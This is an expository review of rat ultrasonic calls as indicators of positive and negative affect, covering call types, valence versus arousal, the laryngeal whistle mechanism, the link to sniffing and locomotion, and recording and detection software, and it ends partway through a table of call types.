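# Rat ultrasonic calls as a measure of positive and negative feeling

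## The two kinds of call and what a measure of feeling must show

Rats (*Rattus norvegicus*) make many of their calls above about 20 kHz, the upper limit of human hearing. From the juvenile stage on, they make two main kinds of call, a long, low one and a short, high one. Rats often make the low call under threat and the high call during play, mating and other encounters they seek out, so researchers count the two kinds to judge whether a rat's state is bad or good. Jirkof, Rudeck and Lewejohann (2019) report in *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* that laboratories have used such counts to compare ways of killing and handling rats.

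Tickling a juvenile rat brings out the high call. *Extracellular Dopamine Levels in Nucleus Accumbens after Chronic Stress in Rats* describes a typical procedure. An experimenter moves a rat 22 to 35 days old into a small bare cage, waits 15 seconds, and then tickles it in four 15-second bouts. In each bout, the experimenter moves their fingers quickly over the rat's back and nape, quickly flips it over, does the same on its belly, and releases it. A microphone about 20 cm above the cage floor picks up a rapid series of very short chirps, many of which jump or sweep in pitch. In *Effects of reduced kinematic and social play experience on affective appraisal*, rats gave an average of 159 high calls per tickling session.

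Rats call differently after an electric shock. In *Male rats emit aversive 44-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations during prolonged Pavlovian fear conditioning*, Olszyński, Polowy and colleagues (2024) gave 46 rats ten foot shocks each in fear conditioning, a procedure in which an animal learns that a signal predicts a shock. Forty-one of the rats gave long, level, low calls, typically from the first shock on. Early in the session, these calls averaged 24.5 kHz and lasted nearly a second. The rats froze about 48% of the time in stretches of the recording with only these calls, compared with 6% before the first shock. Short, high calls made up less than 4% of the calls recorded after the shocks began.

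The two standard types are the 22-kHz call and the 50-kHz call. A 22-kHz call lies between about 18 and 32 kHz, holds a nearly constant pitch and usually lasts more than 300 milliseconds; *Humans correctly assign emotional valence of rat vocalizations* reports a maximum of 3.4 seconds. A 50-kHz call lies between about 35 and 80 kHz and usually lasts 10 to 150 milliseconds. Some 50-kHz calls are frequency-modulated, with a pitch that jumps or sweeps, and others are flat, with a pitch that hardly changes. Rats often make flat calls in fairly neutral settings. At full rate, a rat makes about six 50-kHz calls or about two 22-kHz calls per second, according to Burgdorf, Brudzynski and Moskal (2020) in *Using rat ultrasonic vocalization to study the neurobiology of emotion*.

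The names are labels for types of call, so a long, level call at 28 kHz is still a 22-kHz call. Pitch alone is not enough to identify the type. Thirty-two of the 46 shocked rats also gave long, mostly level calls at around 44 kHz, well inside the 50-kHz range, and an observer sorting by pitch would have grouped them with the calls rats make in play. Very young pups have a separate call, at about 40 kHz, which they give in their first two weeks when separated from their mother and littermates, and which brings the mother to search for them. This call is not part of the measure for older rats.

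### How the calls became a measure

The zoologist John Anderson reported ultrasound from laboratory rats and seven other species in 1954. His rats called at 21.5 to 26.5 kHz, and their calls lasted from a thirtieth of a second to two and a half seconds, according to a review of the early literature, *Ultrasonic Vocalizations by Adult Rats (Rattus norvegicus)* (Baker, Mulligan and Murphy, 1991). Anderson guessed that rodents might navigate by echo, as bats do. In 1955 Rosenzweig and colleagues sent blinded rats through a maze. The rats seemed to navigate by sound, but they hardly ever made ultrasonic calls and probably used the echoes of their sniffing and footsteps.

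Researchers next tried to explain the calls in terms of fighting. In 1972 Sales described long low calls from rats crouching in submission and short high calls during attacks, which suggested that low calls signalled submission and high calls aggression. Later researchers silenced one rat of a pair and found that the intruder under attack had been making nearly all the calls of both kinds, which was evidence against the link between high calls and aggression. Males also give 22-kHz calls for several minutes after ejaculation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the call is simply a distress signal. Bell argued in 1974 that the data showed only that the calls reflect arousal in the caller and raise it in the listener.

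In *Anticipation of play elicits high-frequency ultrasonic vocalizations in young rats* (1998), Knutson, Burgdorf and Panksepp recorded short, high calls near 55 kHz from juveniles in rough-and-tumble play. They also recorded rats kept apart by a screen. Separated rats that had never played called less than playing rats did, but after a single play session they called more than the playing rats. The calls therefore could not be a mere by-product of wrestling, though excitement would still explain them. In a 2002 review of work on behaviour, drugs and brain stimulation, the same three researchers proposed that long 22-kHz calls index a negative activated state and short 50-kHz calls a positive one. Burgdorf and colleagues now state without qualification that frequency-modulated 50-kHz calls reflect positive affect and 22-kHz calls negative affect.

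### Valence, arousal and the missing ground truth

Affect here means a state that is good or bad for the animal, whether or not the animal consciously feels it. Valence is whether the state is positive or negative, and arousal is how activated the animal is. A playing rat and a contented, dozing rat are both in a positive state, but the playing rat is more aroused. It may be as aroused as a terrified rat, whose state is negative. Paul and Mendl (2025), in *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, tie the definition of affect to things an experimenter can observe. A reward is anything an animal will work for, and a punisher is anything it will work to escape or avoid. Rewards and the events that predict them produce positive affect, while punishers and their predictors produce negative affect.

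Bell's objection is serious because arousal clearly affects the voice. Paul and Mendl report that call rate and pitch rise with arousal across mammals, while markers of valence tend to be specific to a species. Suppose a rat gave more calls of some kind the more aroused it was, regardless of valence. It would call more when tickled or shocked than at rest. An experimenter who compared only tickling with rest would wrongly conclude that the call meant pleasure.

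Tickled and shocked rats are both aroused, yet they give different kinds of call, which is the core of the argument that the calls reflect valence. But a tickled rat darts about and a shocked one freezes, so the type of call might depend on movement and have little to do with whether the feeling is good or bad. Brudzynski (2021) partly answers this in *Biological Functions of Rat Ultrasonic Vocalizations, Arousal Mechanisms, and Call Initiation* by proposing that rats have two opposed systems of emotional arousal, each with its own call and each preparing the animal for a different course of action. If that is right, movement normally varies with valence, and "equal arousal" in a good and a bad situation is hard even to define, because there is no single scale on which to match them.

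Unlike people, rats cannot report how they feel, so researchers cannot check a call directly against the rat's affective state. Instead, they put the rat in a situation that ought to produce a known state and judge the measure against that state. Paul and Mendl set out the assumptions behind this approach: signs of affect in people carry over to other mammals; animals are in a better state when they get what they prefer, or what helped their ancestors survive; and drugs that alter mood in people do the same in animals. Any of these assumptions can fail. Male emperor penguins may well not suffer chronic hunger during their long yearly fasts, even though fasting looks like deprivation, and some drugs act quite differently in different species.

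Every test of the calls therefore compares one indirect sign with another. *Positive emotional contagion by laughter-like 50-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations in rats*, for instance, uses the startle reflex, on the assumption that a bad state strengthens it and a good state weakens it. Agreement between several such signs is useful as long as they do not share a weakness. If they all followed only arousal, for example, they would agree with each other but show nothing about valence.

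The reasoning can also become circular. Tivey, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Sex differences in 50 kHz call subtypes emitted during tickling-induced playful behaviour*, write that tickling induces positive affect "as evidenced by" 50-kHz calls. This is fair if other tests have already established what the calls mean, but researchers cannot then cite tickling as proof that the calls mark positive affect.

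Two of those other tests directly measure what a rat will seek out or work for. In conditioned place preference, the experimenter gives a rat some experience, such as a drug or a play partner, always in the same one of two compartments that look or feel different. Later the rat roams freely between them without the drug or partner. Researchers treat the experience as rewarding if the rat spends more time in the compartment where it had the experience, and as aversive if the rat avoids that compartment.

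In self-stimulation, the experimenter implants an electrode in the rat's brain and lets the rat press a bar to switch on a brief current. A rat that keeps pressing is working for the current, so the current is a reward by Paul and Mendl's definition. Burgdorf and colleagues note that stimulation below the cortex often led to compulsive pressing in both people and rats, so the rate of pressing is probably a poor guide to how good the resulting state is.

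### Questions to put to a measure

A measure of feeling must distinguish positive from negative states at equal arousal. *Utilizing vocalizations to gain insight into the affective states of non-human mammals* describes a design that could test this, recording the animal in both positive and negative situations while controlling for arousal. Much of the evidence on rats comes from weaker designs. *Rat tickling*, a systematic review, found more 50-kHz calls in tickled rats than in controls in 15 of 16 experiments. The result is impressively consistent, but where the controls had only a still hand or minimal handling, the tickled rats were also more excited, so the extra calls could reflect arousal rather than positive feeling.

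A useful measure should also reflect the strength of the feeling, so that a worse state produces more calls, or longer or louder ones. In 1991 Baker and colleagues knew of no published report that linked any property of the 22-kHz call to the intensity of the unpleasant stimulus. The later evidence is patchy. Laine, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Sounding the Alarm*, found that calling tracked the strength of the shock in male rats but not in females. When Olszyński and colleagues gave rats ten shocks, 22-kHz calls peaked after the third and then declined, while 44-kHz calls became more common. Counting only the 22-kHz calls would have suggested that the rats' state was improving as the shocks continued.

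Another test is to change the rat's state in some other way and see whether the calls change too. Burgdorf and colleagues report that ordinary young rats respond to tickling almost entirely with 50-kHz calls. Rats that have been through 21 days of unpredictable stress respond to the same tickling with 22-kHz calls, so the difference must come from the rat. Drugs can also change the state, but a drug that makes a rat sluggish will reduce its calling whatever it does to its affect.

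The absence of calls is weak evidence about how a rat feels. Laine and colleagues found that 25% of males and 45% of females gave no alarm calls during fear conditioning. Suppose a female had an even chance of being in the shocked group, and that unshocked rats never give alarm calls, which makes silence as informative as possible. If she is silent, the probability that she was shocked falls from 50% to 0.45/(1 + 0.45), or about 31%. For a male it falls to 20%. That is some evidence that the rat wasn't shocked, but not enough to judge a procedure harmless. Jirkof and colleagues make a similar point about body weight and stress hormones. Normal readings can't distinguish a good state from a neutral one, and weight can stay stable even in mild pain. Likewise, a rat that gives no 50-kHz calls may be miserable, bored or asleep.

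Finally, a measure of feeling must hold across settings, ages and strains. Venkatraman, Bretl and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Induced Ultrasonic Vocalization in Laboratory Rats and Mice*, list age, sex, strain, the type of stress and the way of eliciting calls among the factors that might confound results. Olszyński and colleagues found that 53 of 84 conditioned rats from the common Wistar strain gave 44-kHz calls, compared with only 6 of 49 from a strain with inherited high blood pressure. *Ultrasonic vocalisations in the Flinders Sensitive Line rat* reports that strains also differ in how much they call when tickled.

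In the tickling sessions that averaged 159 calls, differences between individual rats accounted for about half of the variation in counts, which is a good reason to compare a rat with itself on another day before comparing it with other rats. *Rats that learn to vocalize for food reward* shows that training can also change calling, since rats can learn to call for food. The setting can change how useful a call is as evidence of feeling, since rats give flat 50-kHz calls in hostile encounters as well as friendly ones.

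A sign could meet all these requirements and still leave open whether the rat consciously feels anything. Paul and Mendl reserve the word "feeling" for affect that an animal consciously experiences, and they point out that a system could steer an animal towards rewards and away from harm without any conscious experience. Whether rats have such experience depends on which theory of consciousness is correct. Some theories tie consciousness to a system in the cortex, often its frontal part, that collects and represents the results of simpler processing. Proponents of these theories mostly doubt that other animals have experience like ours. Other theories place the origins of consciousness below the cortex, which would mean that a wide range of species have it. Panksepp took the second view and thought that rats feel their emotions. Call counts cannot settle the disagreement, because both views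 are compatible with calls tracking valence.

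## How the brain, breath and larynx make the calls

A rat makes an ultrasonic call by breathing out through a nearly closed larynx. A change in affect can alter the calls only by acting on the brain regions, nerves and muscles that produce them, and anything else that acts on these can alter the calls too. Sniffing and running are the most likely other causes, because rats make most of their 50-kHz calls while doing one or both.

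### From the forebrain to the larynx

Brudzynski's two proposed arousal systems are opposed pathways that rise from the brainstem. One releases acetylcholine and triggers 22-kHz calls. The other, which triggers 50-kHz calls, is the mesolimbic dopamine system. It runs from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens and is central to reward seeking.

Much of the detail about the next steps comes from mice. *Whole-Brain Mapping of Neuronal Activity Associated with Vocal Socialization Behaviors* found a network active during courtship calling that extends from the prefrontal cortex and striatum to the periaqueductal gray, a region of the midbrain. In rats, this region also contains cells active during play and tickling. According to *Hidden in plain sound*, a review of mouse squeaks, the amygdala, cortex and hypothalamus make the region sensitive to company and threat. Stimulating its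 neurons makes a mouse call and inhibiting them prevents calls, but neither changes the call's structure much.

Past the gate, the signal reaches the nucleus retroambiguus, near the lower end of the brainstem. Neurons there connect to motor neurons in the nucleus ambiguus, which control the larynx through branches of the vagus nerve, and to motor neurons in the spinal cord, which drive the muscles for breathing out. Studies in rats support part of this route. *Brainstem control of vocalization and its coordination with respiration* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites work on anaesthetised rats in which stimulating the periaqueductal gray evoked calls and damaging the retroambiguus suppressed them. It also cites evidence that a separate brainstem region helps rats produce high-pitched calls.

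Their own experiments were on mice. They labelled the retroambiguus neurons that were active while males called to females, then blocked those neurons' output with tetanus toxin. All six treated males stopped calling to females. They also stayed silent when the experimenters pinched their tails or shocked their feet, although the shocked mice still tried to escape. An animal can therefore be in pain but unable to call, which matters when judging the effects of any drug or injury that might affect this circuit.

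When Park and colleagues used light to activate the same neurons, the vocal cords closed. In awake mice, an ultrasonic call followed about 39 milliseconds later, and longer pulses of light produced longer calls. Even during two seconds of continuous light, the mice paused to breathe in. Most of the inhibition of the calling neurons comes from the preBötzinger complex, which generates the rhythm of breathing in. When the researchers removed the inhibitory connections onto the calling neurons, the mice took shallower breaths during evoked calling and wheezed as they breathed in. They also sometimes called spontaneously when alone, so a brainstem fault can produce calls outside the situations that normally evoke them.

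Ziobro, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Production of Mouse Ultrasonic Vocalizations and Distress Calls*, tested whether the same neurons in the nucleus retroambiguus are active during squeaks and ultrasonic calls. They stained mouse brains for Fos, a protein that neurons make after being active. Fos appeared along the whole length of the nucleus after ultrasonic calling, but was weaker and mostly towards the tail end after squeaking. They also tagged the neurons active in one session and checked which were active again ten days later. In females that made ultrasonic calls both times, about 75% of the tagged neurons were active again. The overlap was much lower when females squeaked in one session and made ultrasonic calls in the other. Ziobro and colleagues infer that some neurons serve only squeaks, some only ultrasonic calls, and some both. The females squeaked at males but made ultrasonic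 calls with other females, so some of the difference could reflect other things they did in those encounters.

It is not yet known whether separate neurons at this level produce a rat's 22-kHz and 50-kHz calls. Squeaks are audible, and mice have no counterpart to the 22-kHz alarm call, as Sirotin, Costa and Laplagne point out in *Rodent ultrasonic vocalizations are bound to active sniffing behavior* (2014).

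### How a breath becomes a whistle

Rats squeak by vibrating their vocal folds, much as people do when they speak, but their ultrasonic calls are whistles. According to *Ultrasonic Vocalizations Emission across Development in Rats*, when Roberts had rats breathe light gases in the early 1970s, the pitch of their ultrasonic calls changed dramatically but the pitch of their audible calls did not.

Håkansson, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aerodynamics and motor control of ultrasonic vocalizations for social communication*, worked out where the whistle arises by blowing air through larynges taken from dead rats. With the vocal folds pressed together, all ten larynges whistled, at 25 to 61 kHz. With the folds open, only one did. Closing the folds leaves a small gap at the back of the larynx, and air leaves this gap as a thin jet that strikes the inner wall of the thyroid cartilage. Small disturbances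 in the jet travel towards the wall while sound waves travel back up the jet and reinforce the disturbances at certain frequencies. The result is a steady tone whose pitch is

f = n × u / x

where u is the speed of the jet, x is the distance it travels to the wall, and n is a whole number that identifies which of several possible tones the whistle has settled on. In one larynx the jet was about 0.71 mm long and moved at about 33 metres per second, which gives a lowest tone of about 47 kHz. A jet of the same length would need to slow to about 16 metres per second to give 22 kHz.

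In *Laryngeal airway reconstruction*, Riede, Borgard and Pasch (2017) had proposed a different whistle, in which the jet strikes an edge next to a small pouch in the larynx. Håkansson and colleagues filled the pouch with a metal ball, which also blocked the edge. Six of seven rat larynges still whistled at about the same pitch, which is strong evidence against the edge mechanism.

The breathing muscles set the pressure below the larynx, and more pressure makes a faster air jet and a higher pitch. The cricothyroid muscle rotates the thyroid cartilage, which lengthens the jet and by itself lowers the pitch. The thyroarytenoid muscle helps close the vocal folds and mainly switches the whistle on and off.

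Riede and colleagues have measured these pressures and muscle signals in live rats. To measure pressure, they implant a fine steel tube in the windpipe and connect it to a sensor on a small jacket that the rat wears, as *Vocal development in dystonic rats* describes. In live rats, activity in both laryngeal muscles rises with pitch, which seems to contradict the idea that the cricothyroid lowers pitch. Håkansson and colleagues explain that higher-pitched calls involve more pressure, so the muscles must work harder to stop the air from forcing the larynx open.

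Many combinations of pressure and muscle activity can produce the same pitch, so a sound recording alone is not enough to identify the motor commands behind a call. Predicting calls from an emulated brain's motor output would also require simulating the larynx. In the model, changing the jet's length by 0.18 mm shifted the pitch by up to 10 kHz with the same motor commands. Two strains of rat with slightly different anatomy could therefore call at different pitches without any difference in affect.

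The length of a call depends on how long the rat can keep breathing out. Rats can stretch one breath to more than two seconds for a 22-kHz call, while a 50-kHz call fits within a single sniff. Because muscle activity rises with pitch, a 22-kHz call should need weaker contractions than a high 50-kHz call, but the rat has to hold them nearly steady for much longer. In a trill, the laryngeal muscles contract about once every 10 milliseconds, and the pitch rises and falls with them. Håkansson and colleagues reproduced both kinds of call in their model, but they calculated the muscle patterns from recordings of sound and pressure rather than measuring them.

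Sudden jumps in pitch do not coincide with changes in muscle activity or pressure. Håkansson and colleagues suggest that they occur when the whistle switches from one stable tone to another, a change in n. Unlike a trill, a jump may therefore need no separate command from the brain.

### Are some calls by-products of breathing and movement?

In the late 1970s Thiessen and colleagues found that gerbils typically made ultrasound when their forepaws hit the ground after a jump, which suggested that the landing squeezed air out of their lungs. Blumberg argued in 1992 that many small rodents, including rats, make their short ultrasonic calls the same way. As Laplagne and Costa recount in *Rats Synchronize Locomotion with Ultrasonic Vocalizations at the Subsecond Time Scale* (2016), Blumberg relied on the mechanics of breathing and running, scattered reports, and high-speed video of one pair of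 mating rats. Many of the calls in the video came as the female landed from a hop, but Blumberg gave no counts. If Blumberg was right, anything that makes a rat more active should produce more 50-kHz calls, whether or not the rat enjoys it.

The calls are tied to breathing. Sirotin and colleagues fitted five male rats with pressure sensors in the nose and found that they made 50-kHz calls almost only while sniffing quickly, at 5 to 10 breaths per second. Each call began just after the rat breathed in and ended before the peak of the out-breath. The rats made at most one call per sniff, which explains why rats rarely exceed about six 50-kHz calls a second. Because these calls occur almost only during fast sniffing, a rat breathing quietly will make few of them however content it is. But only 15% of nearly 257,000 sniffs included a call, so sniffing alone is not enough to produce one.

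Calling is linked just as closely to running. Laplagne and Costa separated pairs of male rats by a 25 cm gap and found that calling and running speed rose and fell together within about a second. But calling increased about 140 milliseconds before speed did, so landing cannot have been the usual trigger. The rats also called more with another rat nearby than when alone, even at the same speed. The 22-kHz calls that the experimenters evoked with cat scent showed no such link to running.

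Other evidence counts against a purely mechanical explanation. *Specific 50-kHz vocalizations are tightly linked to particular types of behavior* (Burke, Kisko and colleagues, 2017) cites studies in which rats with cut laryngeal nerves moved about normally but did not call. *Flexible Coupling of Respiration and Vocalizations with Locomotion and Head Movements* (Alves, Boerner and Laplagne, 2016) found that rats' breathing was less tightly coupled to their movements than expected from work on other mammals.

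These results rule out the idea that movement simply forces most 50-kHz calls out of the rat. However, excitement could still make a rat both call and run. The effect of company does not rule this out either, since another rat may be exciting without being pleasant.

Burke and colleagues tried to separate the explanations by recording young rats during a two-minute wait for a play partner. Between the first and seventh days, the average number of calls rose from 93 to 182, while the time spent moving fell from 57 to 28 seconds. Over the same days, runs rose from fewer than one to about seven per session and jumps from two to about nine, and nearly every run or jump began with a call. The rats moved less but more vigorously, so the extra calls could still reflect arousal and aren't clear evidence that expecting play raised calling independently of movement.

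Burke and colleagues also argued that if running caused the calls, it should always produce the same type, but their rats made several types while running. The difficulty of telling some types apart weakens this argument. Two people classifying the same recordings agreed on only 36% of the call types, mainly because they confused four similar types, including the three most common during runs. Agreement rose to 98% when they treated those four types as one.

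### Pitch for arousal, modulation for valence

*The Neurobiology of 50-Khz Vocalizations in Rats*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Panksepp, proposes that the pitch of a call reflects arousal and its modulation reflects valence. On this view, rats call at 50 to 70 kHz when moving vigorously and at 20 to 40 kHz when still or frozen. Trills and calls with pitch jumps go with reward, while level calls have no link to reward and may even reflect aversion.

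The long, mostly level 44-kHz calls that rats gave after shocks fit the claim about modulation, but the claim about pitch has less support. Laplagne and Costa sorted about 24,000 calls and found that trills, which are high-pitched, did not reliably increase with running speed. Calls that jumped down to about 30 to 35 kHz became much more common when the rats ran fastest, the opposite of what the proposal predicts. Burke and colleagues similarly found trills mostly during walking and turning, and calls with several jumps in pitch during running and jumping.

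Modulation is therefore also linked to movement. A shift from trills to calls with jumps may only mean that the rat has sped up, so treating all frequency-modulated calls as a sign of pleasure is risky.

### What to record alongside the calls

Researchers who use 50-kHz calls to measure affect should film the rat and synchronize the video with the sound. Laplagne and Costa did this with a 30-frame-per-second webcam and a blinking infrared light. Total distance travelled is too coarse to account for movement, because calling and speed change together within a second. It is better to compare call rates at the same speed and note whether the rat is running, jumping, rearing or resting. It also helps to count trills separately, because a rise in trills is harder to attribute to faster running than a rise in calls with frequency jumps.

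Breathing is worth recording where possible, so that calls can be reported per sniff as well as per minute. The usual nasal sensor requires surgery, which is hard to justify in a routine welfare check. The experimenter should also note whether the rat could hear or smell another rat. If a treated rat goes silent, the experimenter should check that it can still call in a situation that normally prompts calls.

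If tickled rats give more trills than controls even at the same speed and sniffing rate, movement and breathing are poor explanations for the difference. If the difference disappears when speed and sniffing are matched, the result is ambiguous, because a positive state may itself make a rat run and sniff, and matching would then remove part of the effect. Comparing positive and negative situations works better if both make the rat run, such as approaching a reward and escaping a mild threat.

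## Recording the calls and sorting them into types

Call rates, whether per minute or per sniff, are only as accurate as the counts used to calculate them. To count calls, researchers have to record sounds they cannot hear, separate the calls from cage noise, and decide what type each call is. A mistake at any of these steps can make a rat's state look better or worse than it is.

### Microphone, sampling rate and spectrogram

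A typical set-up has an ultrasonic microphone above the cage. In *A Subtype of Ultrasonic Vocalizations during Palatable Food Consumption in Rats*, Murata, Ikedo and colleagues (2026) hung the microphone from the ceiling of a soundproof box about half a metre wide and matched the sound to video to within about 66 milliseconds. The microphone should stay at the same distance from every rat, because faint calls are harder to detect above the background noise from farther away.

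*Communication of adult rats by ultrasonic vocalization* (2009) describes how many older studies used a bat detector, a device that lowers ultrasound to a pitch people can hear. Bat detectors let researchers count calls but reveal little about their shape. Some also respond only to a narrow band of pitches, and Wöhr and Schwarting warn in *Ultrasonic vocalizations as a tool for research on emotion and motivation* that these can miss pup calls outside that band. Similarly, a detector tuned to 22 kHz would miss the long 44-kHz calls that some adult rats give after repeated shocks, so the rats would seem to have calmed down.

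Current studies record the full range digitally. The recorder measures the sound pressure at regular intervals, and the number of measurements per second (the sampling rate) must be more than twice the highest pitch in the sound. Each cycle of a wave has a peak and a trough. With fewer than two measurements per cycle, a fast wave produces exactly the same numbers as some slower wave, and nobody can tell afterwards which one the microphone picked up. For a trill that reaches 80 kHz, the sum is

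2 × 80,000 = 160,000 measurements per second

so the sampling rate has to be above 160 kHz. If a recorder ran at only 100 kHz, the 80-kHz tone would show up at 100 − 80 = 20 kHz, in the range of the 22-kHz call. A filter that removes everything above half the sampling rate prevents this false tone, but it removes the trill too. Ordinary music recording, at 44.1 kHz, captures nothing above about 22 kHz and would miss many 22-kHz calls as well. *Alternating self-administration sessions of cocaine and heroin impact drug-related motivation and vocalisations* used 250 kHz, which covers pitches up to 125 kHz. The portable recorders in *Computational Urban Ecology of New York City Rats* ran at 192 kHz, enough for pitches up to 96 kHz.

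Software then turns the recording into a spectrogram, a picture that shows time from left to right, pitch from bottom to top, and loudness as brightness. A 22-kHz call is a long horizontal bar near the bottom. A flat 50-kHz call is a short bar higher up, a trill is a zigzag, and a call with a jump in pitch is a line that breaks off and continues at another height. Scratching and footsteps usually appear as vertical smears because they contain many pitches at once.

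The software makes the picture by cutting the sound into short overlapping windows and working out which pitches each one contains. Longer windows separate pitches more finely but blur fast changes. *A Reliable and Efficient Detection Pipeline for Rodent Ultrasonic Vocalizations* (Anis, Kellis and colleagues, 2025) used windows of 2,500 measurements taken at 250 kHz, so each window lasted 10 milliseconds and could separate pitches 100 Hz apart. This works for a call that lasts a second, but a trill goes up and down about once every 10 to 15 milliseconds, so a single window averages over most of a cycle. Windows of 2.5 milliseconds follow a trill much better, but they can separate pitches only if they are about 400 Hz apart or more.

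### Finding the calls in the noise

Laboratories contain a lot of ultrasound that people don't notice. Bigelow, Pope and Sohasky (2026), in *Presence of ultrasonic noise in the housing colony affects behavior and physiology*, screened the background noise in their facility and then exposed rats to a 40-kHz tone for two weeks. The exposed rats spent more time in the centre of an open arena than rats kept without added noise, which researchers usually interpret as a sign of less anxiety. But they also spent less time on the open arms of a raised maze, which is usually interpreted as a sign of more anxiety. Background ultrasound can therefore affect the rats as well as the recordings, so it is worth recording the empty room before the experiment starts.

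Other noise comes from the experiment. In *Marked sex differences are observed in heroin acquisition and affective states*, the microphones picked up the drug pump, and Murata and colleagues had to remove sounds of walking and drinking. A person can find the calls by eye in a spectrogram, but this is slow. Netser, Nahardiya and colleagues (2022), in *TrackUSF, a novel tool for automated ultrasonic vocalization analysis*, report that a trained observer needed about 30 hours for a set of mouse recordings that their program processed in about 15 minutes.

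Precision and recall measure how well a program detects calls. Precision is the share of the sounds it marks that are calls, and recall is the share of the calls that it marks. If a rat makes 20 calls and a program marks 25 sounds, 15 of which are calls, the program's precision is 15/25, or 60%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. A program that marked every sound in the recording would have perfect recall but poor precision.

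The main programs work in different ways:

- DeepSqueak treats the spectrogram as a picture and looks for calls in it with a neural network, using algorithms originally designed for self-driving cars, as Scientific American reported.
- VocalMat, which *Analysis of ultrasonic vocalizations from mice using computer vision and machine learning* introduced for mice, first estimates how strongly a call should stand out from the background of that particular recording. A neural network then rejects the remaining noise.
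- ContourUSV, the program by Anis and colleagues, needs no training. It smooths the picture, chooses a brightness cut-off for it, and draws a box around each bright shape that remains.
- USVSEG also relies on conventional signal processing.
- TrackUSF, from Netser and colleagues, cuts the sound into 6-millisecond fragments, keeps the loud ones and groups those with similar pitches. It does not mark where a call starts and ends.

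In *Utilizing synthetic training data for the supervised classification of rat ultrasonic vocalizations*, Scott, Speers and Bilkey (2024) ran DeepSqueak and VocalMat on one quiet and one noisy ten-minute recording of rats. The percentages for both programs on these recordings are calculated from the published counts of hits, false alarms and misses. Anis and colleagues tested several programs on recordings of 27 male rats during fear conditioning and on the rat recordings published with USVSEG.

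| Program | Rat recordings | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSqueak | Quiet (Scott and colleagues) | 87% | 93% |
| DeepSqueak | Noisy (Scott and colleagues) | 5% | 70% |
| DeepSqueak | Fear conditioning (Anis and colleagues) | 23% | 97% |
| VocalMat | Quiet (Scott and colleagues) | 96% | 96% |
| VocalMat | Noisy (Scott and colleagues) | 89% | 95% |
| ContourUSV | Fear conditioning (Anis and colleagues) | 86% | 76% |
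| ContourUSV | USVSEG's recordings (Anis and colleagues) | 84% | 84% |
| USVSEG | Fear conditioning (Anis and colleagues) | 42% | 89% |
| USVSEG | USVSEG's recordings (Anis and colleagues) | 95% | 90% |
| TrackUSF | Male–female pairs (Netser and colleagues) | over 99% | about 60% |

In the noisy recording, only 78 of the 1,470 sounds DeepSqueak marked were calls, a precision of 5%. VocalMat performed far better with the same noise, but the evidence comes from only two recordings. Hits and misses should also add up to the same number of real calls for both programs, but in the quiet recording they total 188 for DeepSqueak and 139 for VocalMat, perhaps because one program split calls that the other joined. The recall figures are therefore approximate. Scott and colleagues also use "hit rate" to mean precision, so comparing papers requires checking the formula as well as the name.

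ContourUSV and USVSEG each did best on the recordings their developers had worked with, an advantage that Anis and colleagues acknowledge. The fear-conditioning recordings contain mostly 22-kHz calls, and Anis and colleagues scored each moment of sound rather than each call. Missing one 900-millisecond call therefore lowers a program's score as much as missing thirty 30-millisecond calls, so these scores are a poor measure of how well the programs detect trills. The two programs were almost equal on the 22-kHz calls in USVSEG's recordings, so ContourUSV's weakness on those recordings seems to be with the 50-kHz calls.

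A program that works well in one laboratory may not work well in another. In the male–female pairs, USVSEG found nearly all the calls but also marked noise, between 10 and 90% depending on the recording. Herdt, Kinzel and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the analysis of murine neonatal ultrasonic vocalizations*, report 99.3% precision and 94.9% recall for a newer detector on mouse pup calls, but they did not test it on rats. Before relying on any program, a laboratory should mark a few of its own recordings by hand and use them to calculate the program's precision and recall.

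DeepSqueak has separate networks for 22-kHz and 50-kHz calls, and *Deep learning algorithms reveal increased social activity in rats* ran them separately. A laboratory that runs only the 50-kHz network can't conclude that its rats made no 22-kHz alarm calls.

After detection, a person should check the results by eye, ideally without knowing which treatment each rat received. Murata and colleagues inspected every sound that DeepSqueak marked, playing some of them back slowly. Deleting false detections improves precision but not recall, so the checker also has to look through stretches where the program marked nothing. Murata and colleagues did this for trills and found that DeepSqueak had detected 439 of 443, an excellent result, though the rats were in a soundproof box.

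### Shared recordings

Comparing programs fairly requires recordings that everyone can use, with the calls already marked. Anis and colleagues released 27 such recordings of rats back in the cage where they had received shocks. They could not use the open recordings from Herdt and colleagues for this because those had no hand-marked calls.

The largest effort to pool recordings is mouseTube, an open database for sharing, archiving and analysing rodent calls. Cahill, Ey and Torquet (2026) explain in *Can you squeak up, please?* that it went online in 2014 with links to mouse recordings, searchable by strain, sex and protocol. In 2022 they began planning to include rats. They hope that researchers will use fewer animals by answering some questions from existing recordings. Entries would be most useful for judging affect if they included video and described what was happening to the rat, since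 the same type of call can occur in quite different situations.

### Sorting by pitch, length and shape

The simplest way to sort calls is by pitch and length, but researchers use different cutoffs. Wöhr and Schwarting define 22-kHz calls as those between 18 and 32 kHz that last at least about 300 milliseconds. Netser and colleagues use a range of 20 to 30 kHz and include calls as short as 150 milliseconds. A 200-millisecond call at 25 kHz would count as a 22-kHz call only under the second definition.

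*Structure of Rat Ultrasonic Vocalizations and Its Relevance to Behavior* used a statistical procedure to find groups of calls. There were three, centred on about 25, 42 and 59 kHz, with average call lengths of about 630, 31 and 9 milliseconds respectively. The middle group consisted mainly of flat calls and the highest of frequency-modulated ones. This supports the usual split, but the researchers had cut calls with jumps in frequency into separate pieces, which partly explains why the calls in the highest group were so short.

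Many studies divide 50-kHz calls only into flat and frequency-modulated calls. *Biological and Acoustic Sex Differences in Rat Ultrasonic Vocalization* finds no consensus on finer categories. Some researchers use three groups: flat calls, calls with jumps, and trills. Wright, Gourdon and Clarke (2010) examined more than 20,000 calls from adult male rats and defined 14 types.

| Type | Shape on the spectrogram |
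|---|---|
| Flat | Above 30 kHz, with an average slope of less than 0.2 kHz per millisecond either way |
| Upward ramp | Steady rise of at least 0.2 kHz per millisecond |
| Downward ramp | Steady fall of at least 0.2 kHz per millisecond |
| Short | Under 12 milliseconds |
| Step-up | One sudden jump to a higher pitch |
| Step-down | One sudden jump to a lower pitch |
| Multi-step | Two or more sudden jumps |
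| Split | Middle part drops to a lower pitch and has an overtone |
| Trill | Rapid zigzag, about 15 milliseconds per cycle |
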